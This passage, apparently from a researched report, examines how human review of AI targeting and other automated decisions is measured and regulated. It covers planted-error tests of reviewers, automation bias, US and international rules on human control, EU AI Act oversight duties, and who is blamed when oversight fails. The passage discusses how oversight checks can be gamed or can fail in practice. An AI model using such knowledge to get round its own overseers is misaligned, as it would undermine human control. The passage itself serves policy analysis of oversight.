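where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones on a quiet day, but 40% and 4% at the busiest time. Sensitivity is about 1.5 in both cases. They can still tell good recommendations from bad ones, but have become more willing to approve. The airport field study found signs of a similar shift when screeners were busy. If sensitivity itself had fallen, the organisation would have more reason to look for missing information, fatigue or lost skill. The formula is a simplification, and *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* recommends a modified version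 for X-ray images.

Time per decision is easier to record but also easier to misinterpret, because a file can stay open while its reviewer does something else. The log should therefore also include what evidence the reviewer consulted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Asking staff whether they had enough time is a poor substitute, because people in the traffic experiment who felt short of time did not reliably do worse than the others.

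The organisation should calculate each of these figures separately for the busiest hours, because those hours matter most and annual averages would hide them. About 100 planted errors at peak load would be enough to reveal a large drop in detection compared with quiet periods, though a small team would have to collect results over months or use a simulator.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A minimum review time is especially easy to satisfy because reviewers can just wait. Planted errors are harder to game if they resemble real past mistakes and change often. When a reviewer misses several, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or retraining. If most of the team misses them, it would make more sense to reduce the workload or remove the system's permission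 to act on those approvals.

Planting errors is safe at an airport because the software reveals each one as soon as the screener responds and then shows the bag again without it. A targeting office would need a stricter safeguard. If a reviewer approved a planted target, the software would have to remove it from the strike list automatically, before the order could reach a weapon. This test is safer in a simulator when a weapon fires within seconds of approval.

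## What laws and military rules require of the human, and who is held responsible

The main rules on human control refer to judgment, control, oversight or precautions, but none specifies how many of a machine's mistakes a reviewer must be able to catch. An armed force can satisfy some of these rules by having a person present to approve an action, while others require a person with enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

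### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that this wording did not change when the directive was revised in 2023, and that American diplomats rely on it at the UN. According to the Arms Control Association, neither version explains which levels are appropriate. In June 2026 the president ordered an update by the end of September, but the 2023 text still appears to be current.

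The directive is more specific about design. The operator's display must clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have warned the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that the system would then fire. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They must verify that tests have shown that the weapon's display and the operators' training let operators exercise appropriate judgment. These provisions require more than a human's presence, although officials can still decide for themselves how much judgment is enough.

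Some of the fastest weapons don't need this senior review. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not people. Operators of supervised weapons must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for them to do so. Suppose a weapon fires four seconds after marking a target, and the operator needs 20 seconds to discover that the target is an airliner. Even with a working stop button, the operator would discover the mistake only after the weapon had fired.

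The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons requires an operator to select the targets, but not to check what the software suggests. The directive also excludes software that is not part of a weapon system, so whether it applies to Maven depends on whether targeting software counts as one, which is unresolved. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes.

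### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally consider this duty part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The article also requires an armed force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone who is present but unable to stop the attack cannot fulfil that duty.

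Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that if software selects or filters what the person making the final decision sees, commanders must find out whether the software and its data are reliable. Having a person make that decision is not enough to meet the duty. The article adds that journalists identified the school from public sources, which suggests that the military could feasibly have done so too.

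The law requires only feasible checks, and what is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. A ship's crew facing a missile can do very little checking. But if the same reasoning applied to a pace that a headquarters set for itself, the headquarters could reduce its own legal duty by demanding more targets per hour. It would be more sensible to ask what checks were feasible when commanders chose the pace. Article 57 doesn't explicitly address self-imposed deadlines, but it covers planners as well as the person who gives the final approval.

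Breaking this rule is not automatically a crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo explains that a war crime requires a wilful attack on civilians or an indiscriminate attack. A gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the necessary intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk. The public evidence is weaker than that, because although commanders reportedly knew that many entries were out of date, nobody has shown that the people who approved this strike suspected the building was a school. International courts have also differed on whether recklessness is enough.

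AI could make such cases harder to prosecute, because investigators may not be able to work out why a system recommended a target. It could also make negligence easier to prove. Bo says that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it, and that failing to configure them properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

### Political promises about human control

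In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. It isn't legally binding. Because a person's presence is not enough, it calls on governments to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But a government could comply by running a course without testing whether its officers catch more mistakes. In Bahner's experiment, practising on missed alarms did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis.

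Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China, in an account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, after Xi met President Biden in 2024, both governments affirmed in their written accounts human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

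Bessent's version requires only that a person be present, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is "involved". If it meant that a person must approve every shot, the US Navy could no longer use Phalanx in automatic mode. The leaders probably meant something looser, but without a written text neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

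Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Targeting software therefore seems to fall outside the draft if a person approves each strike, however quickly.

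The draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for the weapons it did cover, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. By August the draft listed specific measures for human judgment and control, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026). It also prohibited weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. That prohibition matters at machine speed because it applies before anyone switches the weapon on, so compliance does not depend on how fast an operator reacts.

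The group adopted a weaker report in September. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) reports that the group agreed on a definition but diluted the language on control. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Governments also disagreed about what the remaining language would mean. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

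The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the proposed text at about 2 a.m. still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty, but other reports of the outcome agree that the final text was much weaker than most governments wanted.

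The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The compromise adds no duty for the human operator for now, though the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

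### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a more detailed rule for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

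The two articles mostly require a person who can change the outcome, but neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. An organisation could give a trained employee a working stop button and 1,000 cases a day. A regulator might reasonably conclude that such oversight is not "effective", but it would need evidence, such as how often the employee catches errors planted as a test.

When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get past both. If the same blurred photographs mislead both reviewers, up to 20% get past. A second reviewer therefore helps most when they have different information from the first.

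Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants will therefore have a more specific legal duty to provide effective oversight than armies that use it to select human targets.

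### Why blame falls on the nearest operator

When oversight fails, the person who approved the action is easy to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the organisation behind it.

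One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators misread the situation, and public accounts emphasised their errors. Another case is the 2009 crash of an Air France jet. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

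The army board's recommendation to reprimand a Patriot officer in 2003 fits this pattern. But after Vincennes shot down an airliner, the American investigation found nobody culpable. Operators can also deserve part of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company for failing to guard against inattention.

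Elish's argument is therefore most useful as a warning against stopping an investigation at the operator. Investigators who ask only who pressed the button will miss the people who decided what the button did, how many cases the operator handled and what appeared on the screen.

### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can also legitimise flawed systems, because officials can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

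Suppose a government wants to use software that is wrong in 10% of cases, which the public considers unacceptable. It adds a reviewer who catches a fifth of the mistakes. Even if the reviewer never rejects a correct answer, the software and reviewer together are still wrong in 8% of cases. But the system now looks much safer, and the government may get permission to use it.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system. An armed force couldn't publish every detail of a targeting system, but it could show its test results to legislators or independent inspectors with security clearance. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency from opponents, who currently have to show that reviewers are failing, usually without access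 to the records.

### Why a named person still matters

Defenders of human approval can accept much of this and still want a named person to answer for each decision. Someone who may later have to explain a strike has a reason to ask for better evidence or refuse approval. Naming a person also helps an investigation, as when Ramos's commander knew at once whom to question.

This benefit depends on holding the right person responsible. Threatening to punish a reviewer who has five seconds and no second source won't improve the check, and may encourage the reviewer to reject everything or hide mistakes. It makes more sense to hold the reviewer responsible for ignoring a visible warning, and the commander responsible for the pace, the staffing and any decision to skip verification. Each approval record could name both the reviewer and the commander.

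That commander is not always criminally liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders who failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a misled reviewer's honest mistake is usually not a crime. A state can still be responsible for an unlawful attack when no individual is guilty, so victims' families may have a valid claim to compensation.

### Scrutiny in Washington

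The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House, held a hearing on these questions on 16 September 2026. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons, a broader scope than the definition in the UN draft. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

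Later that month, Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the false report about a Chinese ship. In their letter, quoted by IANS, they accused the agencies of putting faster adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". They cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data in the Minab strike, but called the failures only "potential mistakes". Inspectors with full access could check those reports by finding out what the platform showed and who looked at it.

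The senators also criticised the Pentagon's treatment of an AI company, evidently Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier or the government should set such limits. A ban on fully autonomous weapons requires only that a person take part in the decision, so it would not stop a model from suggesting 1,000 targets a day to staff who had no time to check them.

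The Pentagon office responsible for the safe and trustworthy use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month. The armed services and other agencies are responsible for applying the guidance on AI, so the office does not review every use itself. But three people have little time to help them or check whether they follow it. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and define the roles and meeting schedule of the group that coordinates this work.
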